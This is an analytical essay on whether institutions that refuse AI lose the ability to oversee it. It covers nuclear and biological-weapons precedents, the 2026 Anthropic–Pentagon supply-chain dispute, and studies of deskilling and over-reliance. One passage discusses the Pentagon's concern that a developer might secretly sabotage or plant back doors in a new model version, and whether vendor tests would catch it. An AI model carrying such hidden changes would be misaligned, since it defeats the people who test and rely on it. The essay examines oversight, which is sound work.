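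This is decent evidence that Germany did not neglect the problem, but weaker evidence of the staff's skill. The reviewers closed the suggestion about long-term competence because the government had adopted a plan. On engineers, they looked at recruitment statistics and a sample job advertisement. Nobody tested whether the staff could find a flaw in a safety case, and six months was too short for much knowledge to fade.

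Germany's own experts are more pessimistic. In February 2026 the environment ministry's three advisory commissions, on radiation protection (SSK), reactor safety (RSK) and waste (ESK), issued their first joint appeal, *Kompetenzen für Sicherheit und Fortschritt*. They wrote that Germany had for years been on the way to losing its foundation of competence because the subject attracted ever less attention and money. They asked for long-term research funding, better laboratories and more training. Their members come mainly from universities, research institutes, expert organisations and industry, so many of them work in the fields that would get the money. One would therefore expect them to ask for it, though they may still be right. The government, which has the opposite interest, reports that documentation, interviews with departing staff and keen younger colleagues have so far largely made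 up for the loss of experience in the federal authorities.

Kompetenzverbund Kerntechnik, an alliance of research centres, universities and companies, is another interested party. Its *Entwicklungen und Bedarfe der Reaktorsicherheit* (2025) reports that Germany still knows existing types of reactor well and has good software for simulating them. The country has little information and few experimental data on new designs, such as small modular reactors or reactors cooled by molten salt, and nobody has yet adapted and validated the software for them. The alliance warns that without more support, Germany will become a "passive spectator" whose safety depends on other people's expertise.

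If that is right, Germany has kept its existing knowledge but is struggling to keep up with new developments, roughly as Cohen and Levinthal would predict for an organisation with a large stock of knowledge and a shrinking budget for adding to it. This falls well short of lockout, since German experts can describe exactly what they are missing. The exit may not be the main reason for the difficulty, because hardly any of these reactors are in commercial operation, and regulators in countries that favour nuclear power also have little operating experience of them. But a company that wants a licence must give those regulators its data, whereas German experts have to get it through international research projects.

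The gap would matter more if Germany reversed its nuclear exit. Chancellor Friedrich Merz calls the exit irreversible, but the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, is interested in small modular reactors, as atw (2026) reports. If Germany chose to build them, officials would have to license the designs they know least about.

### Italy's longer absence

Italy has been without nuclear power for much longer. In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against it in a referendum. The government took the result as a reason to close the country's reactors, although closure was not on the ballot, and formally closed the last two in 1990. Voters also removed the right of the national electricity company, ENEL, to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Italy therefore gave up a source of practice that German companies still have.

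Some nuclear work continued after Italy gave up nuclear power. A state company, Sogin, has been responsible for dismantling the power stations since 1999. Italy still has no national repository for its radioactive waste, but this isn't clear evidence of lost competence. The government chose a site at Scanzano Jonico, in the south, in 2003, then gave way to mass protests within weeks. Countries with plenty of nuclear engineers have also struggled to find a place that will accept the waste.

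A better test came in 2009, when Italy's parliament passed a law to bring back nuclear power and create a new safety agency. This suggests ministers thought the existing arrangements unfit for licensing new reactors, though governments also create agencies to make a regulator look more independent. Voters rejected the plan in 2011, after Fukushima, and the government abolished the agency that December before it had properly begun work. So Italy never found out whether it could have rebuilt its oversight in time. In 2025 the cabinet approved a draft law for another return. An institution that refuses AI should also expect to revisit whether to use it, possibly more than once and under people who had no part in the original decision.

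### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1943, mainly at what became Fort Detrick in Maryland. President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969 and extended the renunciation to toxins a few months later. The army destroyed its stocks. Some of the laboratories at Fort Detrick switched to cancer research, while the army's medical institute there continued to work on vaccines, treatments and diagnosis.

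National Security Decision Memorandum 35, which set out Nixon's policy, limited the biological programme to research for defensive purposes. It also allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where this was needed to determine what defences the country required. Scientists could therefore keep studying how an agent spreads or how long it survives in the air. This is similar to refusing to deploy AI but continuing to test it, though the US government had the advantage of already having the staff, laboratories and records.

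One criticism is that the country kept too little. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly and greatly expanded its own programme. American officials suspected cheating, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but they did not grasp the programme's scale until a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Secrecy seems a much better explanation for the delay, though people still building such weapons might have read the signs sooner. The convention provided for no routine inspections, and an American weapons programme would not have given Americans access to Soviet laboratories. The British specialists who questioned Pasechnik understood what he told them, even though Britain had abandoned its own offensive work in the 1950s.

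American officials did come to think they needed some practice. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had built a small plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy and used it to make harmless bacteria, to learn how easily a terrorist group could do the same and what traces might give the group away. Reading about fermenters would not have answered those questions as well, which supports the claim's premise that practice teaches things other sources don't. But the officials got that practice from an experiment, without deploying a weapon.

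The same projects also drew the opposite criticism, that defensive work had preserved too much. The convention allows countries to hold biological agents for protective purposes, but makes no such exception to its ban on weapons and delivery devices designed for hostile use. Some arms-control specialists argued that a bomblet is a weapon whatever its builder intends, and that the United States would have protested if another country had built one. The government answered that the ban did not apply because it had designed the model for defence. Intent is hard for outsiders to check, and a secret defensive project can look exactly like the start of an offensive one.

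Keeping dangerous knowledge also carries other risks. In 1975 a Senate committee disclosed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's institute at Fort Detrick, who died before he could stand trial. A National Research Council review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, so the case remains disputed. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the programme that was supposed to protect the country. An armed force that renounced autonomous weapons but kept studying them would have to set similar limits on its research and let somebody outside check that it was keeping to them.

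### How close these cases are to AI

The three governments gave up their technologies in quite different conditions.

| | Germany, nuclear power | Italy, nuclear power | United States, biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice before the exit | About 62 years | About 24 years | About 26 years |
| Pace of change | Slow for existing reactors, faster for new designs | Slow in the first decades after the exit | Faster once genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s |
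| Research after the exit | Publicly funded safety research | Some, alongside dismantling | Defensive research in government laboratories |
| Could it observe practice abroad? | Yes, through companies, regulators and joint research | Yes, though ENEL at first had to stay out of foreign projects | Hardly, because the Soviet programme was secret |

Research continued in Germany and the United States, and a good deal of knowledge survived. But both countries started with decades of experience, and there is no matching case of a government that kept up its research without that experience, so they don't show that research alone is enough to protect an institution that refuses to deploy AI. The American case suggests that being able to watch others matters at least as much as practice at home, since the worst gap in American knowledge concerned a programme that nobody outside could see.

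AI changes much faster than any of these technologies, so experience with it goes out of date much sooner. A German official who spends three years learning how a power station works can use that knowledge for the rest of a career, because dismantling the stations will take decades. Germany's weakness with new designs is therefore a better guide to AI than its success with old ones. But an institution that refuses AI also has less old experience to lose. ChatGPT had been available for less than four years when the moratorium in New York's schools began.

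Private ownership matters more for AI than it did for Germany's reactors, which private companies also ran. The reactors stayed where they were, the operator could not rebuild one quickly, and the TÜV's inspectors were almost always on site. A company that owns a leading AI system can update it in an afternoon, may keep it on computers in another country, and employs most of the people who understand it. Nixon could tell government scientists to stop making weapons and start making vaccines, but a benefits office that refuses AI has no such scientists to reassign.

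In other ways, the capacity for oversight should be easier to keep after refusing AI than after giving up nuclear power. A small team can rent a commercial AI model for an afternoon's experiment, or download a model whose developer has released it, but it can't get a reactor that way. The German exit also closed the industry that had trained and employed the country's nuclear specialists. When a single agency refuses AI, universities still teach it and other employers still use it, so the agency can hire people who gained experience elsewhere, if it can pay them.

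## Check whether the refusal also cuts off access

A small team can rent an AI model for a short experiment only if the developer will supply it and the team's government allows it. On 27 February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Less than six weeks later Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous for public release, and any agency that wanted to examine it needed the company's agreement. This is the closest case to a test of refusing the most advanced AI, though it provides much more evidence about access than about skill.

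### The dispute over limits on use

US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the company and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

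Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI would make possible. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its written limits on these uses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

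The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not decide how the country fights its wars. Joel Thayer likewise argues in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may turn down the government's business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems and keep a veto over lawful operations.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, added a security argument in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box with possible hidden biases or back doors. He cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses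 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use. Michael also recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the military would have to call them for an exception to the limits, an arrangement that a commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike.

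### The ban and the two court cases

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to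 remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The President's order, Hegseth's announcement, and a designation under a 2010 law | A designation under a 2018 law |
| First decision | 26 March: suspended all three | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
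| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | Other agencies may use Anthropic's products | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own and its contractors' defence work |

The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin found no basis for calling Anthropic one. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", and the appeals court held that it does not require a bad motive. The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them in public. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, which would not violate its right to free speech. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain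 risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law does not reach a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request a week later (Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

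### How quickly agencies lost access

Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of the President's order. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, which it provides to other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week, and Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks for all the department's users.

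Agencies also lost access through their contractors. One company that had used Claude to serve the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model. If an agency gets access to AI mainly through contractors, someone else's decision may change what its staff can examine.

The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to support classified work. An institution that refuses a supplier and later changes its mind may have to repeat some of that vetting, and if it turns to a new supplier instead, it may have to start from the beginning.

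The Pentagon could not remove Claude as quickly where it was part of military systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 11 September, more than six months after the order, the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with October as the target. Although it had refused one supplier, it was as keen to use AI as before and was deploying other developers' frontier models adapted for military use.

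### Who could use Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave the model to about 40 organisations, most of which used it to look for flaws in their own systems. By then Lin had suspended the President's order, so civilian agencies were legally free to use Anthropic's products again, but her injunction did not require Anthropic to give any of them access to the model.

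The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign communications for the Pentagon and helps protect military networks, was using Mythos Preview by 19 April. Axios' *Scoop* on the agency relied on two sources, one of whom said the model was also used more widely within the Pentagon. At the time, the Pentagon was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court. The Commerce Department was reportedly testing the model at its centre for AI standards, though some of its offices had removed Anthropic's products in early March.

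The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have access to Mythos. CISA helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend their computers, and their security teams often ask it which threats to deal with first. Axios reported that Anthropic had briefed the agency on what Mythos could do. A briefing is useful, but an agency that cannot run the model cannot check the developer's account of it.

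CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, around nine weeks after the announcement. By then, the White House had still not set clear rules for how the agency should use it, according to DiMolfetta's 17 June report, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

The NSA's access also turned out to be insecure. By 23 June, parts of the agency had lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The ongoing supply-chain dispute was one possible cause. Another was the export controls that the government had put on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, in June, citing a risk that their security restrictions could be bypassed. The government lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with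 the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). An agency can evidently lose a model for reasons unrelated to its own choice of supplier.

### Why CISA had to wait

No report establishes why CISA lacked access to Mythos, and both CISA and Anthropic declined to comment. The ban is one possible reason. CISA belongs to Homeland Security, which had blocked Anthropic's tools across the department, and a security agency with a working relationship with the company might have been among the first to receive Mythos. Officials may also have hesitated to ask for a product that the President had denounced, even after Lin's injunction.

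Other explanations are at least as plausible. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress in April that its resources were more limited than he would like. The White House had also shifted influence over cyber policy from CISA to the national cyber director, who was one of the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies. CISA might therefore have been slow to obtain Mythos even if the government had never had a dispute with Anthropic.

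The timing in June doesn't settle the question either, because CISA may have been part of a general expansion. Around that time, Anthropic planned to widen the release to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

The NSA belonged to the department with the strongest objection to Anthropic, yet it still got the model early. If the ban had determined access, the NSA would probably have waited longer than CISA. Axios attributed the NSA's access to the government's need for cyber defence, and the wish to use a powerful new tool does seem to have outweighed the quarrel. But CISA had a strong need too, so need alone cannot explain who got access. The NSA probably also had more technical staff who could use the model and more influence within the government, though neither has been shown to be the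 reason.

Other institutions should be cautious about relying on exceptions like this one, because a small regulator or benefits office that refuses AI may not get one, however much it needs to examine a particular system.

### Access and skill

The ban cut off access within days, but staff could not have lost much skill that quickly. An analyst who knew Claude's weaknesses on 26 February still knew them on 2 March. The President's order was in force for only 27 days before Lin suspended it. A much longer ban could do serious damage, but nobody measured what staff at any of these agencies could do before or after the order, and the idea that their skills would slowly decline is inferred from other fields.

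Losing access can still do harm quickly. While CISA waited for Mythos Preview, the companies it advises were worrying about attacks by AI, and CISA could not test for itself what the model made possible. Within about two weeks of CISA getting the model, the NSA was using the newer Mythos 5. An overseer that waits nine weeks may therefore receive a system just as others are replacing it.

CISA, the US cyber agency, does not seem to have needed years to catch up once access returned. FedScoop cites a Reuters report from 6 July that CISA was using Mythos to audit government code, less than a month after it got the model. This suggests that the agency had been held back more by lack of access than by lack of skill. The evidence is weak because the report does not establish how well the audits went or how much help CISA had.

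An agency that refuses a single supplier usually loses little practice, and the Pentagon had plenty of other models to work with. But the loss is greatest when that supplier is ahead in the area the agency oversees. In April, Anthropic regarded Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit security flaws as unprecedented. An agency that had to judge what attackers might soon be able to do could not have learned the same things from a less capable model.

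The February order made this worse by telling agencies to cease "all use" of Anthropic's technology, whether they relied on Claude to do their work or ran it to find out what it could do. The Commerce Department's later testing shows that a government can keep a company's products out of many of its offices and still examine the company's models. British intelligence officials had another route to Mythos, through their country's AI Security Institute.

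### Guidance and outside help

Agencies began receiving Mythos before the White House had worked out how they should use it. In April, the White House budget office was preparing rules for access, according to news reports. On 10 June, agency technology leaders were still complaining that they had no clear direction on how to get or use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). A model that can find security flaws in an agency's network raises practical questions, such as who may see the results and whether the model may test a system that is in use. An agency that expects to need such a model can answer many of these questions before it has one.

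The February ban may have delayed this work, since officials had little reason to write rules for a company's products while removing them. The model's novelty is another explanation. Even agencies that had never stopped using Claude would have needed new rules for Mythos, because a tool that attacks software poses different risks from one that drafts memos.

Tom's Hardware relays a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping staff use Mythos and adapt it for specialised purposes. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers took part in active operations. If the report is right, the Pentagon was relying on engineers from a company it had told the courts it could not trust.

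NSA staff who worked alongside Anthropic's engineers could have learned to adapt the next model themselves, or they could have left the difficult parts to Anthropic. A late adopter in a hurry is more likely to leave those parts to the developer, because it has less time to teach its own people and fewer people to teach. The NSA is an imperfect example of a late adopter, because it was among the first organisations to use Mythos and US intelligence agencies had two years of experience with Claude. But if an agency with that background needed the developer's engineers, one that had refused AI for several years would probably need more of them.

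### When an institution cannot test what it buys

Weak oversight can also lead to a refusal. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. Its remaining worry was that the company might sabotage a new version before delivering it. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new version before approving it. Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why those tests would miss a hidden change.

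The appeals judges took the worry more seriously. At a hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court later pointed out that the Pentagon could not avoid the risk by keeping an old version, since it would need newer ones. That is a fair point, and current tests may well miss a carefully hidden change. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If the Pentagon cannot find sabotage by testing, it would still have to trust the new company after changing suppliers.

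An institution may refuse a product because it already lacks the means to check that product. Both courts attributed the Pentagon's decision mainly to other motives, so it is not a clear example. An assessor should still ask whether better tests would have made the refusal unnecessary.

### Measuring access before and after a refusal

An assessor can list the AI systems the institution expects to judge over the next year and find out who must agree before its staff can run each one. These may include the institution's leaders, the developer, a contractor or another part of government. A refusal may affect only some of these approvals. In the American case, a judge could suspend the President's order but could not put CISA on Anthropic's list.

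A drill would provide better evidence than the list. The assessor asks staff to obtain a newly released model, run an agreed test on it and report the results, and records how long each step takes. If staff wait two months for permission and then finish the test in three days, the institution needs better access, and more training would help little. If they get the model the same day but still can't design a sensible test two months later, the institution needs people with the right skills. Running the drill before a refusal and every few months afterwards would show whether access or skills were getting worse.

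## Count what deployment itself does to oversight

An institution that refuses AI may lose practice and access, but it also avoids some harms of using it. Staff who rely on AI may get worse at doing the work alone, or stop questioning its output. The institution may also become so dependent on its supplier that it can no longer switch the system off. An assessor has to weigh these harms against those of refusing, and should consider deployment as it usually happens. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which British public-sector professionals were already using generative AI widely with little guidance. It also describes an audit in which the Open Data Institute put tens of thousands of questions about public services to leading models. Some of the answers were wrong, and the models often did not indicate when they lacked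 information.

### Polish doctors with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) reports how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

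The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. After that, whether the software was on depended on the date of the examination. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after it. The fall was six points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers found that the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

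*Ontological deskilling* gives the usual explanation for such a decline. People who hand a task to a machine lose the repetition and correction that keep a skill sharp, and move from doing the work to monitoring it. But three months is a short time to lose a skill these doctors had built over 27 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. That seems more likely than a loss of skill, and it should be easier to reverse.

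The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. The researchers compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the result. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

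The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, no better than the same doctors' rate before they had AI, although an analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Deskilling might have cancelled out that gain, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

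### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a lasting effect at three Norwegian clinics. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

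The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI. A modest loss is still possible, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors extends down to roughly 23 per cent. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and about 17 months of extra practice could have hidden a decline.

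A Japanese team led by Taishi Okumura followed 53 doctors for three years. Those who had started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert would take. They still did better than a control group when the guidance was off. That system was meant to teach, unlike the colonoscopy software, which was meant to find polyps. A critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

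The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the software away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Doctors' concentration could lapse during regular use and recover some time afterwards. That recovery would be little help to an overseer, who has to notice a failure and take over while the system is in use.

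How much deskilling matters also depends on how an institution checks its AI. A doctor who finds fewer polyps without AI will probably miss more of the ones the software overlooks. Staff who test a system against past cases with known outcomes rely less on their own skill at the task, though someone still has to determine those outcomes correctly. An institution that refuses AI keeps people who do the whole task unaided, and they could provide the correct answers for such a test.

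### How wrong advice affects caseworkers

People may also accept a machine's wrong answer when they could have found the right one themselves. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues measured this in *LLMs in social services* (2026) with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53 to 100 per cent.

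Caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions got 70 per cent of the questions right, against 49 per cent in the control group. But wrong suggestions lowered scores a lot, especially on easy questions. The researchers compared the effects of right and wrong suggestions on 35 of the questions, and their results let us calculate how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. If caseworkers score U unaided, R with a right suggestion and W with a wrong one, the chatbot has to be right more often than (U − W) / (R − W).

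| Questions | Correct unaided (U) | With a right suggestion (R) | With a wrong suggestion (W) | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Only four of these questions were easy, so the first row is only a rough estimate. Even so, a chatbot that helps with hard questions can make people worse at the ones they already answer well. Chatbots still make many mistakes in this field. In October 2026 the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests help with the same food-assistance programme, scored about 77 per cent.

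The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They said they followed its suggestions about 70 per cent of the time, and they did so about as often with a poor chatbot as with a good one. This also led them to reject good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got only 65 per cent correct.

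### Experiments with public officials

Officials have done better than that in some experiments. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports one in which 1,345 civil servants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In an earlier sample of 904 people, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, but the civil servants did not. They took part shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which authorities had used an algorithm that produced discriminatory results, and this may have made them warier. The experiment does not show whether they trusted both kinds of advice too much.

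*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims used a tool that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The officials sent the draft unedited only 22 per cent of the time, and reviewers who did not know which versions had been edited strongly preferred the edited ones. The researchers found no sign of over-reliance. But the agency's leaders had picked the eight officials, who were fairly experienced and had no backlog to clear.

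The largest of these experiments, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), covered 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in one US county. For a random set of families, the teams deciding whether to investigate could consult an algorithm's score of the child's risk of entering foster care. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions, but did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose scores the teams could consult. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone.

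The Colorado officials could check the machine against the claim file, and the child-protection teams could check it against their discussion of the caller's concerns, which the score did not cover. The Los Angeles caseworkers had agreed not to look anything up, and said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. Their results are probably a better guide to how an official would perform when answering quickly about an unfamiliar rule.

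The tool's design also matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose which law applied to illegal content online. Some used an "evaluative" design, which sets out evidence for and against the options, while others received a conventional recommendation with an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people using the evaluative design chose correctly 28 percentage points more often. Citations may also help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in 204 comparisons. Reviewers' accuracy rose by about five points, and they spent over a quarter less time on each requirement.

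*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that compare a person's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice. The first is the share of answers that people change to match the AI, and the second, "weight of advice", is how far they move towards it. For example, an official who puts the chance of fraud at 20 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 80 per cent and settles on 50 has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. Both are better than counting how often staff agree with the AI, which cannot measure over-reliance because staff may have reached the same answer independently. An agency has to calculate either measure separately for right and wrong advice, because following good advice is not a mistake.

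### When nobody is left to review

All these experiments assume that an agency has people to review what the machine produces. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because cuts had left the department without enough staff or contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk-management framework and continuous monitoring of the department's networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and argued for keeping humans involved.

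USDA had shrunk from 110,384 employees to 90,078 by mid-June 2025, according to an inspector general's report described in *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed* (Clayton, 2025). The department planned to hire nearly 16,000 people in 2026, but Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce* reports that it expected most of them only to replace departing staff. Rojas was giving one official's view, and USDA's AI compliance plan lists governance and risk management among the skills the department requires.

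The cuts came first here, so AI did not cause the shortage of reviewers. A department that had refused AI would have been just as short of people, and some of its work would have gone undone, but it would not have responded by letting agents act without review. Rojas's safeguards would also catch some failures much better than others. Network monitoring can reveal an agent that opens files unrelated to its task, but a letter that misstates a farmer's eligibility looks like normal traffic.

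An agency that cannot check every decision can still check a random sample. If 2 per cent of a system's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who examines 150 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Sampling can therefore reveal that the system has a problem, but it does nothing for most of the people whose cases went wrong. It also works only if the reviewer can recognise an error.

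### Why a system becomes hard to withdraw

An overseer must be able to stop a system, and that gets harder the longer an institution uses one. In May 2026 the nonprofit Code for America announced that it was working with Anthropic on tools to help caseworkers with food assistance (GovExec, *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support*, 2026). A benefits office could come to depend on such a tool too much to stop using it, though nothing suggests that this has happened in the project.

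The office would first rearrange its work. If the tool summarises each file, the office may design its forms and deadlines around the summaries and stop asking claimants for information in the order a person would need it. After three years, many case histories may exist partly as scores and notes in the supplier's format, which a rival's product cannot read without conversion. The office's instructions to the model, and any tests it has written, will also suit the way that particular model behaves.

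The loss of staff is probably the hardest effect of deployment to reverse. Suppose 50 caseworkers each decide 20 claims a week, or 1,000 in all. An AI tool raises this to 25 claims each, so 40 people can do the work and the office does not replace the next ten who leave. If the office later finds a serious fault and switches the tool off, the remaining 40 can decide only 800 claims a week, even if they work as fast as they did before. The backlog grows by 200 a week and reaches 2,600 after three months, when new recruits would still be learning the rules. A manager who expects that backlog has a strong reason to call the fault tolerable and keep the tool on.

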